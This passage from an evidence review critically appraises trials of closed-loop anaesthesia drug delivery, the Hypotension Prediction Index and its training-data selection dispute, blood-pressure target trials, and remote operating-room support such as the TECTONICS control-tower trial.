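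The global score can be misleading. A patient who stays at a BIS of 42 for the whole operation has an MDAPE of 16% and no wobble, and so scores 16. That is better than the score of the patient in the table, even though the anaesthesia is closer to being too deep throughout. Medians also ignore brief extremes. If the reading of 60 had been 90, close to fully awake, the MDAPE and wobble would both still be 10%. Only the time in range would change, from 100% to 80%, which would raise the global score from 20 to 25, although an anaesthesiologist would regard those two patients very differently.

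### Time in the BIS range

A meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues, published in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026, pooled the results of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports that closed loops increased the time within 10 BIS units of the target by 17.6%. Patients also spent less time below a BIS of 40 and had their breathing tubes removed sooner. Time above 60 and the use of propofol and vasopressors did not differ.

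A gain of 17.6% could mean percentage points of operating time or a relative increase. For a patient who would have spent 60% of the operation in range, a relative gain of 17.6% adds less than 11 percentage points. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* equates the figure with about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour procedure, which fits percentage points, since 17.6% of 120 minutes is 21. It also reports that time below 40 fell by 17.2%. If time above 60 hardly changed, this fits percentage points too, because the time gained in range would nearly equal the time lost below 40.

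So the loops mostly prevented excessive depth. An anaesthesiologist may err on the deep side for fear that the patient will wake, but this fear doesn't affect a controller set to a target of 50. Oddly, the loops used no less propofol overall. They may have given a similar amount at better times, or some systems may have used less and others more.

Eichhorn's summary gives no confidence intervals, heterogeneity or risk of bias for these results. Earlier reviews give a better idea of how much the results of such trials vary. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017) reported an average gain in time in range of about 17 percentage points across 15 anaesthesia studies (95% confidence interval 11.7 to 23.1), with heterogeneity above 75%. That means more than three quarters of the variation between the trials' results came from real differences, such as the controller or the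 kind of patient, rather than from chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular system would achieve in a particular hospital.

Trial quality is a further problem. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024), in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, searched for trials up to November 2022 and found 32, in surgery and intensive care, of drugs ranging from propofol to insulin. They judged most of the trials to be at moderate or high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes. With closed-loop delivery, patients recovered from propofol 1.3 minutes sooner (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1 minutes). They recovered from muscle relaxants 9.0 minutes sooner, a result on which the trials agreed closely.

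Medical Dialogues reports that, in the newer meta-analysis, closed-loop systems allowed the breathing tube to be removed 1.7 minutes sooner. That is welcome at the end of a long list of operations but probably matters little to patients. The effect on blood pressure is also modest. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, which pools 20 studies and 1,402 people, reports that mean arterial pressure was under control 88.2% of the time with closed-loop systems and 85.1% without them.

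### Noradrenaline and fluid

Closed-loop systems affect blood pressure much more when they control it directly. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, reviewed six trials with 215 patients. In the five trials that measured pressure control, patients under closed-loop control spent 34 percentage points more time within the MAP target and 18 points less in hypotension. Heterogeneity was again over 70% for both results.

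Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe those five trials as perioperative, but according to their table only two, with 68 of the 176 patients, took place during an operation. The other three ran for two to four hours in intensive care, one of them in people with severe brain injuries. There is therefore less evidence for closed-loop noradrenaline delivery in the operating room than the pooled figures suggest.

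The smaller of the two operating-room trials, published in 2021, randomised 30 patients having abdominal surgery, 15 to a noradrenaline loop and 15 to manual dosing. Its primary outcome was the share of the operation with MAP below 90% of the patient's baseline. The larger trial, published the same year, used the same outcome in 38 patients having abdominal or orthopaedic surgery at Bicêtre Hospital near Paris, 19 in each group. In one group, a loop adjusted noradrenaline and decision support suggested 100 ml doses of fluid. Clinicians followed the same treatment plan by hand in the manual group.

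In the Bicêtre trial, the median patient spent 1.2% of the operation below the blood pressure threshold in the computer-assisted group and 21.5% in the manual group, or less than a minute per hour against 13 minutes. With the usual limit of 65 mmHg, the difference was much smaller: 0% against 1.9%, which is about a minute per hour. The loop changed the infusion rate more than 1,000 times per operation, against a median of 15 changes in the manual group. Nobody could make that many changes by hand, but the counts don't show what the anaesthesiologists did with the time they saved.

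Estimated blood loss was about twice as high in the computer-assisted group, so the trial is relevant to the danger that a steady blood pressure can hide bleeding. Even so, the heart's output was higher on average in that group, and lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, was lower after surgery. This suggests that the steady pressure wasn't hiding an untreated shortage of blood, at least with fluid advice and a blood-flow monitor alongside the loop. The researchers attributed the extra bleeding to chance, but their design couldn't rule out the treatment as the cause.

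Minor complications occurred in 42% of patients with the computer and 58% without, a difference that chance could easily produce in 38 patients. It is also disputed whether preventing hypotension helps patients at all, and a trial this small can contribute little to that question. Looking more widely at noradrenaline loops, Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues also found no clear difference in complications or length of intensive care, and they warn against taking better pressure control as proof of benefit to patients.

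*Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports an older trial in septic shock in which the median duration of shock was 28.5 hours in the automated group and 57.5 hours in the control group. Duration of shock looks like a clinical outcome but was not one here, because shock was defined as ending when noradrenaline stopped, and the controller determined when that happened in the automated group. Patients in that group did not leave intensive care any sooner.

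### Remifentanil in burn surgery

*Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports a trial in Lille that randomised 52 adults having burn surgery between 2018 and 2022, 26 to automatic and 26 to manual remifentanil. The software used the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI), a score from 0 to 100 computed from variations in heart rate, in which low values suggest that the body is reacting to pain. It raised the infusion when the average score fell below 50, lowered it when the average was above 75, and stopped it if systolic blood pressure dropped below 80 mmHg or heart rate below 45 beats per minute. An anaesthesiologist controlled propofol by hand in both groups.

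The automatic group received 17.8% less remifentanil, the primary outcome (0.125 against 0.152 micrograms/kg/min). The researchers thought the saving might be clinically irrelevant, and it is uncertain how much of it came from the automation. The protocol already dosed the groups differently during induction, before the automatic mode was switched on. The manual group received remifentanil by TCI at a high target until intubation, while the automatic group received one fixed dose of 1 microgram/kg and then a slow infusion. The total saving over an anaesthetic of about 85 minutes was roughly 2.3 micrograms/kg, so a moderate difference at induction could account for a good part of it.

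The other results are less encouraging than the abstract suggests. Twelve patients in the automatic group had at least one episode of low blood pressure, slow heart rate or a strong reaction to surgery, against eight in the manual group, though with so few patients this difference could be chance. In nine of the 26 automatic cases, the anaesthesiologist interrupted the automatic mode to give extra remifentanil because the patient was reacting. The lower total dose is therefore not clearly a benefit, since these patients needed more than the software gave them.

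The researchers also report that the automatic group spent a median of 4.2% of the operation in such episodes, compared with 19.4% in the manual group, but these medians include only the patients who had an episode. Fewer than half the patients in either group did, so the median across all patients would be zero in both. A fairer reading is that episodes affected somewhat more patients in the automatic group but ended sooner, with a median total of 2 minutes instead of 10.5.

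The software also controlled ANI no better than manual adjustment did. The average ANI was between 50 and 70 for 46% of the time in both groups. BIS was in range for only 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% in the manual group, and for most of the remaining time it was too low, meaning that patients were more deeply anaesthetised than intended. Automating remifentanil did little to control BIS, which depends mainly on the hypnotic drug.

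### From BIS to the patient

Eichhorn reports that Felippe and colleagues conclude that loops have "a superior safety profile in anesthetic depth control". Better depth control does not by itself show that loops are safer. Time in the BIS range is a surrogate outcome, and it is a good one only if improving it also improves the patient's outcome. The main hope is that avoiding excessively deep anaesthesia protects older patients from delirium and from lasting problems with memory and thinking.

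Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) tested this with three loops at once in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*. They randomised 90 people aged 60 or over at Erasme Hospital in Brussels. In the automated group, one loop adjusted propofol and remifentanil to keep BIS between 40 and 60, another gave fluid in 100 ml doses, and a third adjusted the ventilator. In the manual group, anaesthesiologists set the drug targets themselves, using the same infusion software and aiming for the same BIS range. Every patient in the automated group had an arterial cannula and a cardiac output monitor, while in the manual group the anaesthesiologist chose how to monitor blood pressure.

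The primary outcome was the change in the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test scored out of 30, about a week after surgery. The median change was −1 point in the manual group and 0 in the automated group (P = 0.033). This result is fragile because the groups differed slightly before surgery, and when Joosten and colleagues adjusted for each patient's starting score, the difference shrank to 0.7 points (confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6). The median score was 27 in both groups before surgery, a week later and three months later. The groups did not differ on more detailed tests of memory and attention, or on questionnaires about recovery and quality of life.

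The trial's public registry entry gave the primary outcome as the incidence of postoperative cognitive dysfunction, which requires a threshold for who has it, but the published paper used the average change in score. Joosten and colleagues say a one-point change is probably undetectable in daily life, so a count of patients with a serious decline would have been more informative.

Joosten and colleagues found that patients who spent longer below a BIS of 40 tended to lose more points. The correlation was 0.22, so time below 40 accounted for about 5% of the variation in the change in scores. Existing vulnerability may explain part of this correlation, because a vulnerable brain can produce a low BIS at an ordinary dose.

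A larger trial soon tested the same idea with a single system. Mahr, Bouhake and colleagues (2021), in *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion of Propofol*, assigned patients over 50 to closed-loop (143 patients) or manual (61 patients) dosing, both guided by BIS. The closed loop kept BIS in range 84% of the time, compared with 74% for manual dosing, and used less propofol. Within three days of surgery, 13% of the closed-loop group and 16% of the manual group had a neurocognitive disorder, defined as a fall of more than 20% on at least three test scores. The relative risk was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.57), so the effect of the closed loop might be anything from a 62% reduction in risk to a 57% increase.

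These trials are too small to settle the matter, so the best evidence comes from larger trials of anaesthetic depth that did not use closed-loop control. In the American ENGAGES trial, Wildes and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,232 older patients having major surgery to EEG-guided anaesthesia or usual care. Guidance reduced the median time with a suppressed EEG, a sign of very deep anaesthesia, from 13 minutes to 7. Delirium occurred in 26% of the guided patients and 23% of those given usual care. More of the guided patients moved during surgery (22% against 15%). In ENGAGES-Canada, Deschamps and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in 1,140 heart surgery patients and found delirium in 18% of both groups.

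The Balanced trial, by Short and colleagues (2019), compared a BIS target of 50 with a target of 35 in 6,644 patients and found no clear difference in deaths after a year (6.5% against 7.2%). But in a substudy of 515 patients, delirium was less common with the lighter target (19% against 28%). Smaller trials had mixed results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized trial*, found that BIS guidance reduced longer-lasting cognitive disorders but not delirium. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Anesthesia Guided by Bispectral Index* reports better visual memory after three to five days, but not after three to five months.

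These results may differ because Balanced tested a larger difference in anaesthetic depth than ENGAGES. Balanced deliberately kept half its patients deeply anaesthetised, and avoiding that may well prevent delirium, whereas ENGAGES compared guidance with usual care. Comparing a closed loop with manual dosing is closer to ENGAGES, particularly when both groups aim for the same BIS range. Expecting a loop to reduce delirium noticeably would be optimistic unless the local anaesthesiologists routinely keep older patients very deeply anaesthetised.

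### Who ran the trials

Staff can't be blinded to whether a computer is adjusting the pump, but patients and the people who test their memory afterwards can be, as in the Brussels trial. Monitors record BIS and blood pressure automatically, so nobody is likely to misreport them. The remaining risk of bias is that the two groups received different care apart from the automation.

In the Brussels trial, differences between the anaesthesiologists probably affected the results. Three of the investigators managed all the patients in the automated group, while colleagues not involved in the study managed the manual group. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of having three enthusiastic investigators deliver it. Joosten and colleagues discuss this problem. Only those three had learned to use all the systems together, and if they had also managed the manual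 group, its care would not have represented standard practice. A better design would train more anaesthesiologists and have each of them treat patients in both groups.

The Bicêtre trial had a similar imbalance, because patients in the computer group had an extra expert in the room, an investigator who supervised the systems in addition to the anaesthesiologist in charge. The anaesthesiologists in the manual group may not have known that they would be judged on blood pressure. Based on earlier cases, the researchers had expected patients in the manual group to spend about 12% of the operation in hypotension, but the median was 21.5%. Chance or a different mix of operations could explain the difference, but part of the computer's advantage still came from a control group that did worse than expected.

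Many of the people who ran these trials had a financial interest in the result. Rinehart and Cannesson, two authors of the Brussels trial, partly own Sironis, which developed the trial's fluid loop and licensed it to Edwards Lifesciences. They and Joosten are consultants for Edwards. Another author, Ngai Liu, co-founded MedSteer, whose patents cover drug delivery guided by brain activity. Joosten, Rinehart and Cannesson also designed the noradrenaline loop used in the Bicêtre trial, for which a patent application was under way. As early as 2007, *Closed-loop anaesthesia delivery system (CLADS) using bispectral index*, a trial of 40 patients, gave the system's patent number in its abstract.

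These commercial interests are a reason to want independent replication, which would be more useful here than another trial by the same groups. They don't make the BIS and pressure results wrong, and the engineers who build a controller are often the only people able to run it. Nor does a commercial interest guarantee a favourable paper, since Liu also co-authored the trial by Mahr and colleagues, which reported no proven benefit for cognition. Licensing trials, such as those of AsisTIVA in Japan and of end-tidal control for vapours, involve a regulator, but the sponsor may still have a stake in the result.

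### Rare harms

The trials say least about the harms that worry people most, such as a patient waking during surgery or a pump delivering a massive overdose. Suppose that about half of the 1,898 patients in the 2026 meta-analysis, roughly 950, had a closed loop, and that none of them suffered a particular harm. The true risk need not be zero. If each patient has a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

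$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Patients without an event | Risk that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 26 (automatic group in the burn trial) | 1 in 9 |
| 143 (closed-loop group of Mahr and colleagues) | 1 in 48 |
| 950 (about half of the 2026 meta-analysis) | 1 in 317 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In studies where every patient is interviewed afterwards, about one or two in a thousand remember being awake during surgery. If a loop doubled that risk from one to two in a thousand, there would still be a 15% chance of no cases among 950 patients. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The burn researchers claimed to have demonstrated safety, but a harm affecting one patient in ten could have gone unseen in their group.

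Pooling doesn't fully solve this, because the 950 patients were not all on the same system. A software fault in one controller might affect only the 50 or 100 people treated with it. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues faced the same limit when they assessed major complications with noradrenaline loops. Their relative risk was 0.73, but the range they predicted for a future trial ran from 0 to 1,607, which rules out neither a large benefit nor a large harm. They rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate, which seems generous.

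The patients and the supervision were also unusually favourable. The Brussels trial excluded people with cardiac arrhythmias, pacemakers, severe kidney disease or earlier cognitive impairment, and the Lille trial excluded people with abnormal heart rhythms. Someone who knew the system well watched it throughout. In Brussels, the anaesthesiologists overrode the upper dose limit for propofol in nine of the 45 patients and for remifentanil in 13, to keep BIS in range. In Lille, an engineer stood by in case the software malfunctioned. An absence of accidents under those conditions reflects both the loop and its supervisors, so a hospital that uses the loop without similar supervision can't assume the same safety record.

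## Trials of prediction, alerts and remote support

Unlike a closed loop, a warning helps the patient only if somebody acts on it, so trials of decision support test the software and the anaesthesiologist's response together. When a trial finds no benefit, the prediction may have been poor, the anaesthesiologist may have ignored it, or the treatment may not have helped. All three explanations arise with the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), the best-studied of these tools.

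### From pulse wave to warning

Hatib and colleagues (2018) developed HPI for Edwards Lifesciences, using recordings of arterial pressure. Each heartbeat produces a wave whose shape depends on how hard the heart contracts, how full it is and how stiff or relaxed the vessels are. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the algorithm uses the 23 most predictive features of that wave, out of more than 2.6 million possible combinations. The model that combines them is a logistic regression, as *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains. In outline, it has this form:

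$$HPI = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{23}x_{23})}}$$

The *x*s are the waveform features and the *b*s are weights fitted to the recordings. A weighted sum of 0 gives a score of 50, and a sum of about 1.7 gives 85, the usual alarm threshold. The score is meant to predict a MAP below 65 mmHg lasting at least a minute, ideally 5 to 15 minutes ahead. A score of 85 doesn't necessarily mean that the patient has an 85% chance of hypotension, because the weights also reflect how common hypotension was in the training data.

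The score does not identify the cause of the predicted hypotension, so the trials pair it with a treatment protocol. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, asked anaesthesiologists to act when HPI rose above 80, using a second set of measurements to help choose the treatment. If the volume pumped per heartbeat varied a lot with breathing, the heart was probably underfilled and the patient received 250 ml of fluid. Other measurements pointed to relaxed blood vessels, which call for a vasopressor, or a weak heartbeat, which calls for a drug that strengthens the heart. An anaesthesiologist might therefore give fluid at a MAP of 74 mmHg, well before an ordinary alarm would sound.

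### Less hypotension, but no fewer complications

Most HPI trials measure the time-weighted average (TWA) of MAP below 65 mmHg, which combines the depth and duration of hypotension. If MAP is 60 mmHg for 18 minutes of a three-hour operation, it is 5 mmHg below the threshold for that time, which amounts to 90 mmHg-minutes. Dividing by the 180 minutes of surgery gives a TWA of 0.5 mmHg.

Two 2020 trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) had different results. Wijnberge and colleagues analysed 60 patients in Amsterdam and found a median time-weighted average of hypotension of 0.10 mmHg with HPI and 0.44 mmHg without it. Median time in hypotension was 8 minutes with HPI and 33 minutes without. Maheshwari and colleagues randomised 214 patients and found a median time-weighted average of 0.14 mmHg in both groups. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal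 Surgery* gives the researchers' possible reasons for the lack of difference, which are that the warnings came too late, the protocol was too complicated, or anaesthesiologists ignored the alerts. Maheshwari's control group also had only about a third as much hypotension as the one in Amsterdam, so there was less to prevent.

Maheshwari and colleagues suggested a lower threshold and a simpler protocol, and *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia* accordingly used an alarm threshold of 75. A lower threshold gives clinicians more time to respond but produces more false alarms.

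Later trials mostly supported the Amsterdam trial's findings. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, a meta-analysis, found that HPI reduced the time-weighted average (TWA) of hypotension by 0.23 mmHg and the time in hypotension by 16 minutes (95% confidence interval 7 to 26). Results varied widely between trials, with heterogeneity around 90%. Treatment guided by HPI can also raise blood pressure too far. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with data from 99 patients, HPI reduced the median TWA from 0.50 to 0.16 mmHg, but patients had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a vasopressor.

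Some of the gains may come from continuous monitoring rather than prediction. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* analysed 96 women having caesarean sections and found a median TWA of 0.24 mmHg with HPI against 1.67 without, along with less nausea and vomiting. But the HPI group wore a finger sensor built for continuous measurement, while the control group had non-invasive blood pressure monitoring. If that meant an intermittent cuff, the sensor could have helped even without the HPI score.

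A fairer comparison would give both groups the same monitor and treatment protocol and show the score to only one of them. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* came close by including a third group whose anaesthesiologists followed a blood-flow protocol without HPI. HPI reduced the median time in hypotension from 46 minutes with ordinary care to 7. But the control group's anaesthesiologists couldn't see the advanced monitor, and with 25 patients allocated to each group, the trial was too small to reliably separate the effect of the score from that of the protocol.

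The trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues was large enough to look for a benefit to patients, with 917 people having abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Edwards took no part in running it. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the HPI group and 7.0% of the standard group, a risk ratio of 0.89 (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications overall were slightly more common with HPI (31.9% against 29.7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

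The interval is wide enough to include a reduction of nearly half in kidney injury. The researchers didn't collect blood pressure readings during surgery or record how closely anaesthesiologists followed the protocol, so nobody knows whether the HPI group had less hypotension. All the hospitals already used HPI, and their anaesthesiologists may have applied habits learned from it to patients in the standard group.

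A smaller trial by Habicher and colleagues, which *Year in Review 2025* summarises, measured both hypotension and kidney injury in 150 patients having lung surgery. HPI guidance reduced hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in five of 75 patients with HPI and three of 71 without.

### The dispute over the training data

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, raised a more basic objection to how the training data were selected. The developers took examples of waves not followed by hypotension only from stretches in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg, but they put no such restriction on the examples that came before hypotension. A MAP of 70 mmHg could therefore appear in the data only if hypotension followed, although in real patients MAP often stays at 70 or recovers.

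An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 MAP readings, 600 are above 75 mmHg and 400 are between 65 and 75. Hypotension follows 20 of the higher readings and 80 of the lower ones. The "predictor" is a crude rule that sounds an alarm whenever MAP is 75 or less.

| | All readings | After dropping uneventful readings of 65–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, hypotension follows | 80 | 80 |
| Alarm, no hypotension | 320 | 0 |
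| No alarm, hypotension follows | 20 | 20 |
| No alarm, no hypotension | 580 | 580 |
| Uneventful readings without an alarm | 64% | 100% |

Excluding the hard-to-classify readings removes all 320 of the rule's false alarms. A model trained on data selected this way is likely to rely on MAP itself, because MAP separates the two groups so well that the other waveform features add little. The model also performs better on validation data selected in the same way than it would during an operation.

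The developers and their colleagues replied with a new analysis (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024). They went through the recordings of about 2,000 patients forwards in time, scoring each reading by what happened next. They reported that the area under the curve five minutes ahead fell only from about 0.96 to 0.92. (This is the probability that a reading followed by hypotension scores higher than one that isn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This is good evidence that HPI can predict hypotension, but it doesn't show that HPI predicts it better than MAP, the only other variable in their analysis that did well.

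Mulder and colleagues (2024) compared HPI with a MAP threshold in noncardiac surgery and found them equally effective. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison using measures closer to what an anaesthesiologist cares about: how long before the event the alarm sounds, how often it is right and how many events it misses.

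Alarms are hard to score when clinicians act on them. If an alarm sounds, the anaesthesiologist gives noradrenaline and the pressure holds, the alarm counts as false. *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index* therefore excludes 20-minute windows in which a MAP below 70 suddenly changes, since that suggests treatment. But this method still includes slower responses to treatment and excludes some spontaneous changes.

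If HPI is largely a MAP threshold, an HPI alarm mostly prompts the anaesthesiologist to treat earlier, at a pressure in the seventies. That could still reduce hypotension, and the trials suggest it does. A hospital could then get much of the same effect by raising an ordinary alarm's threshold above 65, without buying new equipment. However, *Intraoperative hypotension in patients having major noncardiac surgery*, a systematic review, found that low-pressure alarms had inconsistent effects on hypotension. The treatment protocol may matter more than the choice of alarm.

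### How many alarms are false

*Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* reports that the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) had a sensitivity and specificity above 80% in early validation studies. Sensitivity is the share of hypotensive events that an alarm precedes, and specificity is the share of uneventful intervals without an alarm. If both were exactly 80% and hypotension followed 5% of 1,000 intervals, alarms would precede 40 of the 50 hypotensive events and would also sound in 190 of the 950 uneventful intervals.

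| | Hypotension follows | No hypotension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms (17%) are followed by hypotension. If each interval lasts five minutes, the 1,000 intervals cover 83 hours of surgery, and the anaesthesiologist hears nearly three alarms an hour but only about one correct alarm every two hours. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since 760 of the 770 intervals without one (99%) pass without hypotension.

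The proportion of alarms that are correct depends partly on how common hypotension is. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested HPI in intensive care, where hypotension was common. At a threshold of 85, HPI had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%, and 64% of alarms were correct. Those figures imply that hypotension followed about a quarter of the intervals. If it followed only 5% of them, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 22% of alarms would be correct.

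Alarms in that study also came shortly before hypotension, with a median warning time of just under four minutes at a threshold of 90. That is enough time for a vasopressor to act, but a fluid bolus may still be running in when the pressure drops.

An anaesthesiologist who treats all 230 alarms in the table gives 190 treatments for hypotension that would not have occurred. One who has learned that most alarms are false may start ignoring them, as may have happened in Maheshwari's trial. The opposite habit, following the machine when other evidence contradicts it, is called automation bias. Raising specificity from 80% to 95% would cut the false alarms from 190 to about 48, which would help more than any gain in sensitivity.

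### Does preventing hypotension help patients?

Even a perfect warning is useful only if preventing hypotension prevents harm. Patients whose blood pressure falls during surgery have more kidney injury, heart injury and deaths, but frail patients and those who bleed are more likely to have low pressure and would do worse anyway. Researchers have to randomise patients to different pressures to find out whether low pressure itself causes the harm.

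In *Hypotension-Avoidance Versus Hypertension-Avoidance Strategies in Noncardiac Surgery*, Marcucci, Painter and colleagues compared MAP targets of at least 80 and at least 60 mmHg in the POISE-3 trial, at 110 hospitals in 22 countries. They also varied whether patients kept taking their blood pressure tablets around the time of the operation.

Other trials tried to tailor the blood pressure target to each patient. In IMPROVE-multi, German anaesthesiologists based it on the patient's average pressure at night (reviewed in The Bottom Line's *Individualized Perioperative Blood Pressure Management in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*). PRETREAT, a Dutch trial, used a preoperative model to predict the risk of hypotension. The trial's targets were 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, rising with the predicted risk, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery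 Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025).

The BP-CARES trial (Zhao, Zhang and Xie, 2025, *Intensive vs conventional intraoperative blood pressure management on cardiovascular events*) and the HISTAP trial (Cecconi, Cortegiani and colleagues, 2026, *HIgh versus STAndard blood Pressure target in hypertensive high-risk patients*) compared a fixed blood pressure target of 80 mmHg with a conventional one.

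| Trial | Patients | Effect on blood pressure (higher or tailored target vs control) | Main outcome (higher or tailored target vs control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISE-3, Marcucci and colleagues | 7,490 | Significant hypotension in 22.6% vs 28.4% | Vascular death, heart injury, stroke or cardiac arrest: 13.9% vs 14.0% |
| PRETREAT, American College of Cardiology | 3,247 | Not in the summary | Disability score at six months: 17.7 vs 18.2 |
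| BP-CARES, Zhao and colleagues | 1,477 | Median 1 vs 8 minutes below 65 mmHg | Death or heart and circulatory complications, including stroke: 14.5% vs 13.6% |
| IMPROVE-multi, The Bottom Line | 1,142 | 6 vs 48 mmHg-minutes below 65 mmHg | Kidney or heart injury, cardiac arrest or death: 33.5% vs 30.5% |
| HISTAP, Cecconi and colleagues | 630 | Average MAP 88 vs 77 mmHg | Death or major organ dysfunction: 38.1% vs 48.9% |

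The first four trials found no benefit. PRETREAT resembles HPI most closely in that it also used a prediction to decide whom to treat more actively. Its investigators stopped it early for futility and put the probability of benefit at 0.1%. This must refer to a benefit large enough to matter, because the credible interval in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025) ran from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse, so a small improvement is still quite likely.

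IMPROVE-multi raises the most doubt about the benefit of HPI. Hypotension fell from 48 to 6 mmHg-minutes over an operation of about three and a half hours, which reduces the TWA by roughly 0.2 mmHg. The reduction in the pooled HPI trials was 0.23 mmHg. So German anaesthesiologists produced about the same improvement without HPI, and their patients had no fewer complications. The comparison is rough, and the average reduction in mmHg-minutes in the HPI meta-analysis was about twice as large as the German one.

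In HISTAP, by contrast, kidney injury was less common with the higher blood pressure target (23.5% against 33.7%). All the patients were at least 60 and were being treated for high blood pressure, and people used to high pressure may need it kept higher than others do to keep blood flowing through the kidneys. Critical Care Reviews' *HISTAP trial* shows that the improvement was confined to mild and moderate cases. Four patients in each group had severe kidney injury, and the higher target did not reduce deaths or heart complications. More patients in the higher-target group received noradrenaline (40% against 23%) and red cells (12% against 7%).

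A history of high blood pressure can't fully explain the difference, because every patient in POISE-3 was on blood pressure tablets too. But POISE-3's main outcome didn't include kidney injury, and every HISTAP patient had continuous blood-flow monitoring and a fluid protocol. HISTAP's definition of kidney injury also included milder cases than the one in IMPROVE-multi, where kidney injury was slightly more common with the individual target. An earlier trial, INPRESS, also found less organ dysfunction with individual targets, as Critical Care Reviews notes.

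Meta-analyses average across these differences. *Effect of individualised versus routine intraoperative blood pressure management* (2026) pooled ten trials with 5,842 patients and found a risk ratio for kidney injury of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.07). A larger analysis of 15 trials and 15,603 patients, reported in ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets in Noncardiac Surgery* (2026), found a ratio of 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06) and no effect on deaths. Both found less delirium with higher or individual targets, though the larger analysis reported that this evidence was inconclusive. The GUARDIAN trial may reduce the remaining uncertainty. BiotechHunter's *The GUARDIAN Trial* lists a planned 6,254 patients, a target of at least 85 mmHg and a primary completion date of December 2026.

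These trials don't show that low blood pressure is harmless, because anaesthesiologists still treated it in the control groups. Four trials set those groups a minimum target of 60 or 65 mmHg, and PRETREAT left the decision to the anaesthesiologist. The trials tested whether removing the last few minutes of mild hypotension helps, and for most patients it apparently doesn't. Reduced hypotension is therefore a weak surrogate outcome for both HPI and automatic noradrenaline.

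### AlertWatch and the control tower

AlertWatch, a program for the operating room, combines live monitor readings with the patient's medical record. It flags problems across the body, such as low blood pressure or breaths that are too large, whereas HPI covers only hypotension. Kheterpal and colleagues (2018) compared operations with and without AlertWatch. Patients spent less time in hypotension and received fewer excessive breaths when it was used, but they had no fewer complications. The study did not randomise patients, so anaesthesiologists who chose to use the program may also have been more careful.

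Researchers in St Louis tested an "Anesthesiology Control Tower", where clinicians monitored many operations at once using a version of the AlertWatch software and passed on to the operating room only the alerts that seemed important. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which reports the pilot trial, says the filtering was meant to reduce alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding when there are too many alarms.

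*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care* (2025) reports the full trial, TECTONICS, which covered 71,927 operations between 2019 and 2023, far more than any other decision-support trial described here. Each day the computer assigned every operating room to either the tower's support or usual care. A tower team had to include at least one senior anaesthesiologist and a coordinator, and up to 54 rooms could be running at once. Machine-learning estimates of each patient's risk helped the team decide which cases to review in advance.

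The results were almost identical in the two groups. Within 30 days, 1.8% of patients in each group had died. Kidney injury occurred in 7.0% of patients with the tower and 7.1% without, and respiratory failure in 3.2% of both groups. Among intensive-care patients tested for delirium, 32.6% had it with the tower and 32.1% without.

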